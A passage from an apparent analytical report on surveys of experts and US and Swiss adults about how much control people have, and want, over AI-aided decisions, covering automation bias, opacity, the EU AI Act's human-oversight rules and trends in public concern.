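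The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) put identical questions to US adults in July 2025, so the experts' answers can be compared with the public's. On individual agency, 49% of the adults expected more negative change, 11% more positive change and 23% a fairly equal amount of each, while 12% didn't know. The public was only slightly more likely than the experts to expect harm, but much less likely to expect a benefit. The experts were volunteers, so the comparison is between American adults and these 301 people, not experts in general.

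### Influence over decisions in the 2026 canvassing

For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), the center invited more than 4,000 experts between December 26, 2025 and February 12, 2026, and 386 answered at least one question. Within ten years, 82% expected AI to have a significantly larger role in daily life and in key systems of society, while 13% expected this in 20 to 30 years. Respondents were then asked how much of human activities and decisions AI would "influence, guide or control" at that time. "Most" or "nearly all" was the answer from 56%, and another 24% said nearly half.

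The 56% here answered a different question from the 56% who answered No in 2022, and the two figures are easily confused. AI influences a decision whenever it makes a recommendation, even one the person is free to ignore. A borrower who asks a chatbot to compare five loans and then picks one herself has made a decision that AI influenced but she controlled. An expert who expected most decisions to be like hers could have answered Yes in 2022 and "most" in 2026 without changing their mind. The 2022 question was about 2035, while the 2026 respondents were thinking of whatever year they expected AI to have the larger role, which for some was around 2050.

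A third of the 2026 respondents expected people to be more satisfied than dissatisfied with AI at that time, 31% expected the reverse, and another third expected equal amounts of both. So at least some of the experts who thought AI would influence most decisions did not expect people to be mainly unhappy about it. According to Anderson and Rainie, many wrote that people would passively accept AI's influence and feel no need to be resilient.

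Loss of agency was the leading worry in the 2026 written answers, as it had been in 2018. The 2018 prompt had mentioned "autonomy and agency", whereas the 2026 essay question was about resilience, new vulnerabilities and ways of coping, and didn't mention agency (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026). This makes the 2026 ranking better evidence, but only slightly, because the multiple-choice questions came first and one of them raised the prospect of AI controlling decisions.

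The Imagining the Digital Future Center goes further in *The Essays*, writing that most participants were "most concerned" about the decay of agency and the outsourcing of human thought. But only 251 of the 386 wrote anything, and Anderson and Rainie don't give a count in their summary of how many raised each worry. They used large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to help identify the themes. Of the 197 essay writers who answered a question about their own use of such models, 19% said they had used them somewhat and 7% said the models had made a significant difference.

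Elon's researchers also use "agency" quite broadly. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reported "low confidence in retaining human agency" from a May 2026 poll of 1,505 US adults. It based this on the finding that 55% were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically and evaluate information, while 15% were. Critical thinking is a useful part of agency, but a borrower can see what is wrong with a refusal letter and still be unable to change the decision.

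| When experts answered | Number | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 2022 | 540 | Whether companies will design systems so that people can easily control most tech-aided decisions by 2035 | 56% no, 44% yes |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 301 | How AI will have changed individual agency by 2035 | 44% mostly negative, 29% mostly positive, 16% equal, 8% little or no change |
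| December 2025 to February 2026 | 386 | How many activities and decisions AI will influence, guide or control once it has a much larger role | 56% most or nearly all, 24% nearly half |

These results don't establish a trend in expert opinion, and neither does the rise in pessimistic answers from 37% in 2018 to 56% in 2022, because the question changed each time. The respondents also changed, but not completely, so the canvassings neither track a fixed group nor are independent of one another. Downes and Marc Rotenberg, a campaigner for AI regulation, for example, contributed in 2016, 2022 and 2026. To find out whether experts have become more pessimistic since ChatGPT, Elon would need to ask the 2022 question again in the same words, ideally of the same 540 people.

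## The reasons experts gave for expecting less control, or enough

In 2022, 56% of the experts did not expect easy human control, and 44% did. Pew Research Center sorted their written reasons into six themes, three on each side, but did not count how many people gave each one. The pessimists thought that the owners of these systems gain little by giving control away, that people prefer convenience, and that the technology is too complex for users to assert themselves. The optimists thought that laws and norms catch up with technology, that customers will demand control, and that some systems will allow more agency and others less. Several of these reasons are replies to one another, so it makes sense to weigh them together.

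### What companies gain by giving users control

Christopher Savage, a specialist in law and regulation in Washington, agreed that a well-designed system could help people make rational decisions in their own interest when outcomes are uncertain. But he said most people will use systems that someone else builds and runs. He suspected that most of these builders have no interest in encouraging such decisions and would rather steer people in particular directions, so he expected their systems to do that.

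This argument does not assume that anyone means harm. Daniel Berleant, a professor of information science, said that software developers work to a list of requirements, so they will not address human agency unless it is on the list. Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of military technology, told Pew Research Center that real control would also be expensive to provide, because users would need to see how a system works, and showing them would undermine the intellectual property that the company's profits depend on.

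Alejandro Pisanty, a professor at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, named government as a second obstacle. He expected companies and governments to decide how these systems are designed, partly by cooperating and partly by fighting, with citizens having very little influence.

In reply to Savage, Robert Atkinson, who runs the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that if a system does not improve people's lives, they will not use it and the company will not be able to sell it. A telecommunications expert gave the example of American cars. Most have automatic transmissions, but many now let the driver change gear by hand because buyers value being able to override the machine.

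Atkinson's argument works well for cars because the driver pays for the car, notices when it performs badly and can buy a different one. A loan applicant can do none of this with scoring software, because the bank is the customer. Marti Hearst, who heads Berkeley's school of information, expected systems that help set bail or judge teachers to take no input from the people affected, since input "is not in the interests of those imposing the decisions". The problem is worse in government, the subject of Pisanty's point, because people can't switch to a competing welfare office.

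Atkinson also thought automated decisions would on average be more accurate and timely than human ones, "or else they wouldn't be used". But a bank could sensibly choose a slightly less accurate score if it cost a small fraction of what a loan officer's time costs. Thomas Levenson, who teaches science writing at MIT, listed this saving among the reasons AI would become embedded in decisions.

Even when users are the customers, companies may satisfy them without giving them control. Peter Rothman, a lecturer in futurology, gave the example of satellite navigation. He cited evidence that it weakens people's ability to find their way and thought a better design was possible, but said nobody makes one because drivers are happy with what they have.

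Peter Suber, who directs Harvard's Open Access Project, gave what seems to me the most balanced forecast on this point.

He expected companies to sell tools that help people decide, because there is "big money in it". But he thought the tools would oversimplify the user's situation, and that some would promote the developer's interests or the developer's idea of what is good for the user. A shopper could find such a tool easy to control and still be steered toward the choice its developer wanted.

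### Convenience and the choice to delegate

Paul Jones observed that people rarely change a search engine's defaults. He explained this with Zipf's law, which he took to show that people tend to do whatever takes the least effort. Each time an automated result pleases them, they trust the system a little more and check it less. Alan Inouye of the American Library Association went further, writing that "many or most users don't actually want control" as long as the recommendations are generally on target.

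Chris Labash, who teaches communication and innovation at Carnegie Mellon, agreed that people would hand over many important decisions, but did not think they would lose their agency as a result. He guessed that they would delegate willingly and still decide what to delegate. Jane Gould, the founder of DearSmartphone, gave an example from her family, who decided to drive from Switzerland to England for a holiday and let the car's navigation system choose the route and the charging stops. She was happy with that, but would not want AI to choose the destination.

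John Lazzaro, a retired Berkeley engineering professor, thought people would give up too much control under this division, because "granular decisions are where the true power of being human lives". His example was Gmail, which suggests words and whole replies until the writer struggles to sound like herself. Someone who accepts every suggestion still decides whom to write to and roughly what to tell them. Whether she has lost anything important depends on how much she cares about the wording, which may matter more to her in a letter of condolence than in a reply confirming a dentist's appointment.

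Labash's argument also assumes that people have a real choice about whether to delegate. John King, a former dean at the University of Michigan, described the choice websites offer over cookies, the small files many sites use to track visitors. Visitors can accept cookies and get everything, or refuse them, do extra work and get less, without being able to tell how much less. Most accept. Presumably some don't mind the tracking and others do but think refusing is pointless, and the website's records look the same for both.

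### Testing convenience against resignation

In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015) tried to tell these two groups apart. Joseph Turow had studied marketers' use of personal data for years before he took part in the 2016 canvassing. Marketers claimed that Americans knowingly exchange their data for benefits. Turow and his colleagues suspected that many were instead resigned, meaning they believed an undesirable outcome was inevitable and felt powerless to stop it.

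A made-up example shows why both motives lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a supermarket offers a $5 discount to shoppers who let it record their purchases. Ann would pay only $2 to keep her shopping private, so she takes the discount. Beth would pay $20, so she would refuse if that kept her shopping private. But she believes that marketers will almost certainly find out what she buys anyway, and that refusing lowers the chance by only 10 percentage points. Refusing is therefore worth only 10% of $20, or $2, to her, and she takes the discount too. The two would behave differently only if the supermarket offered a way to keep purchases private that Beth trusted.

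In February and March 2015, a survey company interviewed a probability sample of 1,506 American internet users by phone for Turow and colleagues, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Of these, 84% agreed that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 65% agreed that they had come to accept having little control over it. Turow and colleagues counted the 58% who agreed with both as resigned. If the two answers had been unrelated, about 55% (0.84 × 0.65) would still have agreed with both, so the 58% mostly reflects how many people agreed with each statement separately.

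Interviewers also asked whether people would let their usual supermarket collect information about their grocery purchases in exchange for discounts, and 43% said yes. Far fewer approved of such deals in principle. For example, 91% disagreed that a discount made it fair for companies to collect information without their knowledge. Turow and colleagues averaged the answers to three statements like this and classed 21% of people as supporters of tradeoffs.

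| Group | Share of everyone | Share of those who took the deal | Share of the group who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resigned | 58% | 57% | about 42% |
| Not resigned | 42% | 43% | about 44% |
| Supports tradeoffs | 21% | 32% | about 66% |
| Does not support tradeoffs | 79% | 68% | about 37% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and the 43% who took the deal overall, so its figures could be off by a few points because of rounding.

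Turow and colleagues concluded that people who give up their data are more likely to do so while resigned than after weighing costs and benefits. They worded this carefully, because resigned people were no more likely than others to accept discounts in exchange for their data (the correlation was −0.01, compared with 0.56 for support for tradeoffs). Most people who accepted were resigned because most people in the survey were resigned. The survey therefore does not show that resignation makes people give up data, although that claim appears on the report's cover. It does count against the marketers' view that people willingly trade data for benefits, since about two thirds of those who accepted did not support tradeoffs in principle.

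Interviewers then told people what the supermarket might work out from their shopping. Acceptance fell to 33% if it would infer whether they tended to buy low-fat foods, and to 19% if it would infer their race or ethnicity. Someone who weighs benefits against drawbacks should change her mind when she learns of a new drawback, so the drop fits cost-benefit thinking, although Turow and colleagues saw it as further evidence against it. Resignation explains the drop less well, because Beth, who thinks marketers will find out anyway, would have little reason to change her answer. More than half of those who first said yes did change theirs in at least one case, so many of them probably thought that refusing would achieve something.

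The Consumers Council of Canada's *the grocery shopping app dilemma* cites a 2023 American study in which nearly 80% of consumers felt they had little control over what marketers could learn about them. The figure was 65% in 2015, but differences in wording or sampling could explain part of the gap. The 2023 figure also measures only perceived control, so it does not show how many people were resigned in Turow and colleagues' sense.

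In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow call resignation a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. King had a similar suspicion about cookies, that those who benefit from users' data would make it easy to give up control and resist anything that made control easier to keep. If this is right, Savage's argument about incentives explains part of what Jones attributed to people's preference for low effort.

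Why people leave defaults alone matters for forecasts. If they do it because they like convenience, better controls will change little by 2035, but if they have given up, they might well use controls they believed would work.

### Over-reliance by people who are meant to decide

Roff was also worried about people who haven't chosen to delegate anything. She told Pew Research Center that studies show people working with machines "become pretty lazy when it comes to being vigilant" and trust systems whose limits they do not understand. Researchers call this over-reliance, or automation bias. A loan officer who over-relies on a score, for example, believes she is making the decision herself.

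Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, with a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

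If these percentages apply to the 28 correct and 12 incorrect suggestions among the last 40, the very experienced radiologists were right about 71% of the time overall, and the inexperienced ones about 62%. The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time, so review by the very experienced radiologists added almost nothing to accuracy in this test, and review by the inexperienced ones reduced it. The software was wrong unusually often, and radiologists in a clinic have more information and more at stake. But the participants were trained people doing their own job, with full authority to ignore the suggestions.

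Even attentive overseers may miss errors if they see only what an AI has produced. Tom Wolzein, a media analyst, pointed out that a person's final decision could be logical and ethical but still wrong if AI had produced all the information in front of them. Micah Altman, a social scientist at MIT, expected nominal decision-makers to see mostly automated analyses and summary scores, which would leave them little to do except flag obvious anomalies or "add some additional noise". For example, a loan officer who sees only a score of 480 and a recommendation to refuse has no basis for disagreeing.

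Adam Nagy, a research coordinator at Harvard, added that an overseer may follow the software only when it agrees with their prejudices. He noted that unaccountable decisions are a risk with or without automation, which is a fair reason not to assume that a loan officer would have done better alone.

### Three sources of opacity

Alan Mutter, a consultant and former Silicon Valley chief executive, told Pew Research Center that the public could hardly control AI systems, because most people won't know who built them, how they work, what data they use, how they were trained or whether they have been manipulated. Kathryn Bouskill, an anthropologist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, thought people were already "grasping for control" of systems that their makers oversell. She saw a "huge chasm" between developers and the public, and wanted public conversations to close it.

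Whether conversation would help depends on why people cannot understand a system. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company may keep its system secret. People may lack the technical skill to understand what the company discloses. Or the system may have learned from so much data, and combine so many factors, that no one can work out how it reaches a decision, even with the code in front of them.

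| Source of opacity | At the bank | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The credit agency won't reveal what goes into the score. | Disclosure, or an independent auditor with access |
| Lack of skill | The agency publishes its formula, but the borrower can't read it. | Education, or an expert who acts for the borrower |
| Scale of machine learning | The score depends on thousands of interacting factors that even its developers can't follow. | A simpler model, tests of its results, or no machine learning for this decision |

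Most of the items on Mutter's list concern secrecy. A company could reveal who built a system and what data it uses by publishing a page of text. Bouskill's conversations would mainly help with lack of skill. Neither would help much with the kind of cybersecurity system one application designer described, whose analysis was too complex for the computer to explain.

Personalisation adds a problem that disclosure to individuals cannot fix. Bodo and colleagues point out that each user of a personalised service sees something different, usually alone, and so cannot compare it with what others see. A shopper may know exactly what price an app offered her without knowing that her neighbour paid less. Someone would have to collect results from many users to notice the difference, and companies have little incentive to share them.

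Altman gave the best reply to the argument from opacity. Human decisions are often opaque too, and an auditor can rerun software thousands of times with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a loan officer's decision. Altman thought meaningful control would require truthful explanations, including what would have changed the result, such as the borrower owing $2,000 less and being approved. He doubted that the technical and legal work on this would keep up with the spread of automated decisions over the following 15 years.

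Andrew Nachison, of an American coalition for fair lending and community investment, expected new laws to give people more insight into mortgage and insurance decisions, but wrote that "transparency is not the same as agency". The survey by Turow and colleagues supports his point. People who knew more about how marketers use data were more likely to be resigned to giving up theirs, contrary to the common view that people do so mainly because they don't understand what happens to it.

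### Checking the legal forecast

Rotenberg, who campaigns for AI regulation, made the optimists' clearest legal forecast. He told Pew Research Center that over the next decade governments would enact laws for AI systems that affect fundamental rights and public safety. He expected these laws to set high standards, including for human oversight, and said that "systems that do not meet these standards will be shut down".

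Other experts doubted that governments would do enough to keep people in control. Rich Salz, an engineer at the internet company Akamai, expected businesses to deploy systems "before government can catch up". Berleant thought governments would require human agency only if something compelled them to, and he did not foresee anything that would. Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist, thought it would probably take a disaster to create enough public pressure for stronger laws.

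The first two parts of Rotenberg's forecast soon came true in Europe. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, so experts in 2022 already knew roughly what it might contain. The EU adopted it in 2024. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, sorting job applications and deciding on welfare benefits.

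The third part is still untested because the EU has postponed the duties, which were due to apply to most of the uses on that list from August 2, 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law took effect on July 27. It moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

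This gives Salz's view some support, since banks and employers have been using such software all along. But Rotenberg's forecast runs to about 2032, and even the later date falls several years before that, so the delay is weak evidence against it. The delay does show that lawmakers can move a deadline at the last minute. Meanwhile, a European borrower can still rely on the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions, as OQ did.

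Even with full enforcement, Yes would not be the right answer to the 2022 question. Article 14 does not apply to ordinary shopping recommendations, music suggestions or navigation apps, which probably make up most of the tech-aided decisions in a person's life. It also requires that someone be able to override the system, but the radiologists in the mammography experiment could do that at any time. Knowing about automation bias may help overseers a little, but the Act cannot ensure that they disagree with the software when they should.

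J. Nathan Matias expected society to ask which humans are in control. He also asked whether those humans understand the consequences of their systems, whether they do anything to reduce the harm, and whether anyone will hold them accountable for failures. Article 14 deals mainly with understanding and the ability to intervene, and gives both to the bank's staff. A separate article entitles the applicant to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions, which reduces secrecy but does not let her change the result.

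Matias's argument is also the best reply to Labash, because the people who choose what to delegate are often not the people affected by the decisions. Ben Waber, who runs a workplace analytics company, wrote that automated systems will remain under the control of "the humans with power within those organizations". Henning Schulzrinne, an internet engineer, expected income and social standing to determine who can contest an automated decision. He compared this to air travel, where economy passengers rebook online while business-class passengers get help from a person.

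## US adults and AI experts on control in their own lives, 2024 to 2026

In the canvassings, experts forecast how much control people in general would have by 2035. In 2024, Pew instead surveyed the American public and people whose work or research relates to AI, and asked both groups about their own lives. The groups disagreed sharply about whether AI was exciting, but more than half of each wanted more control over it.

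### The paired surveys of 2024

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys of 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. The adults were a probability sample from Pew's panel. To find experts, Pew's researchers listed authors and presenters at 21 AI-related conferences held in 2023 or 2024, on subjects ranging from engineering to policy and ethics, and looked up email addresses for those who lived in the United States. Experts had to confirm that they lived there and that their work or research related to AI.

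These people work more closely with AI than many of the experts in the Pew and Elon canvassings. But as in those canvassings, their answers represent only the people who replied, and McClain and colleagues did not weight the answers.

The answers on control are in a chapter of the same report, *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025).

| Answer in 2024 | US adults | AI experts |
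|---|---|---|
| Have little or no control in whether AI is used in their lives | 59% | 46% |
| Have a great deal or quite a bit | 14% | 23% |
| Would like more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |
| Are comfortable with the amount they have | 19% | 38% |
| Are not sure | 26% | 4% |
| Are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| Are more concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |

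The experts felt somewhat more in control than the public did, but twice as many of them reported little or no control as reported a lot. A poor understanding of AI is probably not the main reason people lack control, since most of those who work on it don't feel firmly in control either. An engineer may know exactly how credit scoring works and still be unable to stop her bank from using it on her.

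McClain and colleagues introduce the control questions by mentioning debates over how hard it is to opt out of AI. Pew Research Center (2025) also interviewed 30 of the experts at length. One, who works in government, wanted companies to include ways for people to "either opt out or to correct anything" that misrepresents them. A borrower, for example, could do either without understanding the software.

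### Wanting control without disliking AI

The experts and the public differed by only 2 points in wanting more control, but by 36 points in being more excited than concerned. This suggests that wanting control is not just another way of expressing hostility to AI, because the experts would then have wanted it much less than the public did.

Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited, while 57% wanted more control, so at least 42% of all the experts wanted more control without being mainly concerned. Many of these may have been equally excited and concerned. Since 47% of the experts were mainly excited, at least about 4% were mainly excited and also wanted more control (47 plus 57, minus 100), though the real share is probably a good deal higher.

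The same calculation shows very little about the public. Fifty-five percent of adults wanted more control and 51% were mainly concerned, so these could be almost entirely the same people. The experts' answers show that someone can want more control without being hostile to AI, but hostility may still be part of why other people want it.

The 2-point gap is also partly due to how many people were unsure. A quarter of adults didn't know whether they wanted more control, compared with 4% of experts. Among those who gave a definite answer, about 74% of adults (55 out of 74) and 60% of experts (57 out of 95) wanted more. That 14-point gap is still much smaller than 36 points, but it suggests that the more worried group is more likely to want more control. Leaving out the unsure assumes that they would eventually split in the same proportions as everyone else, which is doubtful, since some may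 not care.

Among the experts, women were more likely than men to want more control (67% against 54%) and less likely to be mainly excited (30% against 53%), which is consistent with enthusiasm making people less concerned about control. Experts at universities were more likely to want more control than those at private companies (61% against 50%), although almost the same share of each group said they had little or none now (47% and 46%).

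Trust in companies may explain some of that last difference. Pew Research Center found that 60% of the university experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A professor who is excited about AI may still not want her insurer to use it on her medical records. But this explanation is only plausible, because university and company researchers differ in many other ways.

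### Wanting more control and accepting help

In June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues asked 5,023 US adults the two control questions. When it came to whether AI is used in their lives, 13% felt they had at least quite a bit of control, 30% felt they had some, and 57% felt they had little or none. Sixty-one percent wanted more control over how it is used, 17% were comfortable with the control they had, and 21% were not sure. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) gives the full answers, splitting the 57% into 40% who said "not too much" and 17% who said "none".

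In the same survey, 73% said they would let AI assist them at least a little with day-to-day tasks. Most of these chose "a little", and only 13% chose "a lot". At least 34% of all adults (73 plus 61, minus 100) must therefore both accept AI's help and want more control over it. That is more than half of the 61% who wanted more control.

These answers are easy to reconcile, because a person who asks AI for help chooses the task and can ignore the result. She has less control when somebody else uses AI to make a decision about her. Pew Research Center asked half of the respondents to imagine applying for a loan online and learning that an AI program would make the decision. Fifty-seven percent said they would feel more negative about applying, and 8% said they would feel more positive.

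Differences by education are some of the best evidence that wanting control is different from disliking AI. Among adults with a postgraduate degree, 69% wanted more control, compared with 51% of those with a high school education or less. Yet postgraduates were less likely to be more concerned than excited about AI (43% against 54%) and more likely to rate its benefits for society as high (33% against 20%). People with less education were much more often unsure about control. Excluding those who were unsure, postgraduates were still slightly more likely to want more control (82% against 75%).

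The overall share of people who want more control can hide a possible link between feeling powerless and wanting control, as the results by age show. Kennedy and colleagues found that 74% of people aged 65 and over felt they had little or no control, compared with 42% of people under 30. In both groups, 59% wanted more control, but the older group was far more often unsure. Only 7% of older people were comfortable with the control they had, compared with 29% of younger people. Among those who had a view, nearly nine in ten older people wanted more control, compared with about two thirds of younger people.

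### Testing the rise from 55% to 61%

The share of adults who wanted more control rose by six points between August 2024 and June 2025. Pew's margin of error in 2025 was 1.6 points. For a simple random sample of 5,410 people, the size of the 2024 survey, the formula gives 1.3 points. If weighting widened that margin in the same proportion as in 2025, it was about 1.5 points. The margin on the difference is then

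√(1.6² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.2 points

The rise is nearly three times the margin of error on the difference, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain it. A 95% interval for the true rise runs from about four points to about eight. Because Pew rounds its percentages, the measured rise could have been closer to five points, but that is still well outside the margin. If the 2024 margin had been twice as wide, the margin on the difference would still be only 3.4 points. Both samples came from Pew's panel, and any overlap between them would tend to make the comparison more precise.

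Even a real difference in the answers can come from the questionnaire. In Pew Research Center's list of the 2025 questions, the control questions follow two about telling AI-made pictures, video and text from human work. Just over half of respondents were not confident that they could tell the difference. Pew gives no earlier results for those two questions, so they were probably new in 2025. Having just admitted that AI might fool them could have led some people to want more control. This effect is unlikely to account for all six points, but it could account for some.

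The share of people who were unsure fell from 26% to 21%, while the share who were comfortable fell only from 19% to 17%, so most of the net change came from fewer people being unsure. Over the same ten months, the share who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 40% to 47%. Perhaps people form an opinion about control as they learn more about AI, and most of those who form one want more control.

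More people wanted control, although they didn't feel they had less of it or worry more about AI than before. The share who felt they had little or no control went from 59% to 57%, a change within the margin of error. Two surveys are too few to tell whether the desire for control is rising over the long term or rose only once.

### What people wrote about AI's risks

In 2025, 57% of US adults rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew asked half of the sample to give reasons for their rating, and 1,515 people in that half had rated the risks as high or very high. The last column shows each share of this group multiplied by 0.57, which converts it to a share of all adults.

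| Reason for rating the risks as high | Share of those asked | Approximate share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% | 15% |
| AI makes information less accurate or harder to trust | 18% | 10% |
| People may be unable to control AI | 17% | 10% |
| People will use AI for bad purposes | 11% | 6% |
| Job loss | 9% | 5% |

About one adult in ten therefore rated the risks as high and mentioned control when asked why. Far more may share the worry, because Pew asked only for the "main reason", 16% of those asked gave no answer, and people who rated the risks as medium weren't asked. The 10% and the 61% who want more control over AI in their own lives also measure different things, since someone who wants to turn off the AI in their phone may think the main danger to society is fake videos.

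Pew Research Center divides the 17% into "AI taking over" (9%) and "No control over AI" (8%), but these labels still cover very different worries. Kennedy and colleagues quote a man in his sixties who says society is slow to regulate AI, and faster legislation would address much of his complaint. A new regulator might do nothing to address the worry of someone who thinks machines will resist every attempt to switch them off. The coding puts both worries under human control of AI, and the published shares don't show how many people held either one.

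Even "taking over" is ambiguous. Kennedy and colleagues also quote a schoolteacher who listed curiosity, critical thinking and creativity as traits that "AI is slowly taking over from us". They use her reply to illustrate the erosion of human abilities. That seems right, because she worried about children who never learn to think for themselves.

Her worry is close to what the experts in the canvassings called a loss of agency. Of those asked, 27% mentioned eroded abilities and connections, and most of them (22% of those asked) thought AI would make people too dependent, lazy or less inclined to think. John Lazzaro's complaint about Gmail's suggestions would probably have been counted in that group too. The 10% therefore leaves out some people who worry about agency and includes some who don't fear that machines will escape human control.

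Pew asked the other half of the sample about AI's benefits. Of the 421 people who rated them as low or very low, 7% gave a reason about human control, and 27% mentioned dependence, laziness or thinking less.

### Concern and use in 2026

Pew surveyed 5,119 adults about AI in February 2026 and 3,488 in June. The published results include neither control question, although Pew held back results for some questions in both surveys. The 2025 answers are therefore the latest available to compare with the 2026 findings.

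The June survey does extend Pew's longest series on AI, which tracks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The figures below come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
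| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July to August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase in concern came between December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the following summer. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the 2021 question asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began by explaining what they do. Pew had already changed that wording by December 2022, when the answers were almost the same as a year earlier, so the change can't explain the jump. The rise from 50% to 52% over the last year is within the margin of error for the difference between those two surveys, which is about 2.4 points.

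The overall share of adults who were mainly concerned stayed stable, but the shares in two age groups moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. McClain and Park concentrate on the young, but the fall among the older group is nearly as large. If the wish for control follows concern, the two groups should also have moved in opposite directions on control. Pew could check this by repeating its control questions.

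People have also used AI more without becoming more positive about it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2024. Sixty-three percent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Adults were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than on their own lives. Forty percent expected it to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one, compared with 31% and 23% for their own lives.

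Answers to the control questions depend partly on what people mean by AI. When Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and 2% named social media. None of the published categories is about credit scoring. Chatbots are among the easier kinds of AI to avoid, though, and half of adults do avoid them. People who say they have no control over whether AI is used in their lives may be thinking of something harder to avoid, such as the AI summaries that now appear above search results.

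US adults may also be unaware of much of the AI that affects them. McClain and colleagues found that in 2024, 79% of AI experts thought people in the United States interacted with AI almost constantly or several times a day, but only 27% of adults thought they did themselves. By February 2026, the share of adults had risen to 36%. A borrower who doesn't know that software scored her application can't consider it when she estimates how much control she has.

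Americans also have little faith that government will give them control. In February 2026, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Gottfried and colleagues report that this share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats but fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, which probably explains much of the change. The wish for personal control was far less partisan when Pew last measured it in June 2025, with 63% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans sharing it.

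The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), written by a pollster, reports that 86% of the business owners and senior executives the pollster surveyed thought full ownership and control of the AI they use should be a priority. It also describes young Americans in focus groups who worried that AI was shifting control from workers to employers. More control for executives could easily mean less for the people they hire. The post gives no sample sizes or full question wordings, so the 86% is only a rough indication.

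### Present control is not a forecast

Pew's two control questions cover people's present control and their wishes, not their expectations. The 61% who wanted more control in 2025 might expect to gain it through new laws or to have even less in ten years, but Pew didn't ask. The rise from 55% to 61% therefore doesn't show that more people expect to lose control, and it can't be compared with the 56% of experts who answered No in 2022.

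In 2025, 40% of US adults told Pew they thought AI would make people worse at making difficult decisions, while 19% thought it would make them better. In February 2026, 71% expected the increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure. In June 2026, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Skills, privacy and jobs all affect how much control people have, but none of these questions was about who will make the decisions.

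The closest question Pew asked was whether AI will ever reach a point where respondents would trust it to make important decisions for them. In June 2025, 13% said it would, 54% said it would not and 33% were unsure. These answers are forecasts of respondents' own trust, and someone who expects never to trust AI with an important decision may still expect her bank to use it for one.

The answers had also shifted since August 2024, when 63% said they would never trust AI to make an important decision for them and 23% were unsure. The share who said they would come to trust it was 13% both times. So more people had decided that they wanted control over AI, but fewer were certain that they would never let it make such a decision.

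## Which decisions people want humans to keep

Most Americans doubt or deny that they will ever trust AI with important decisions, but their answers vary widely when pollsters ask about specific decisions. Most accept AI in the search for financial crime, but most want it to have no role in governing the country. A Swiss survey from before and after ChatGPT's release provides some of the best evidence on how these preferences differ between decisions and have changed over time.

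### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

Baumann and colleagues gave nearly the same questionnaire to 1,514 adults in January and February 2022 and to a different sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT roughly halfway between the two waves. By the second wave, 96% of respondents had heard of it and 45% had tried it.

Respondents considered seven decisions: identifying fake news on a social network, setting a liability insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, stopping a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. For each, they rated how acceptable it would be for AI to decide, on a five-point scale from "not acceptable at all" to "definitely acceptable". They also chose the best of the four arrangements described earlier, from AI only to human only. They could answer "I don't know" to either question.

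| Best way to make the decision | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decision with human oversight | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI-assisted human decision | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Human only | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| I don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

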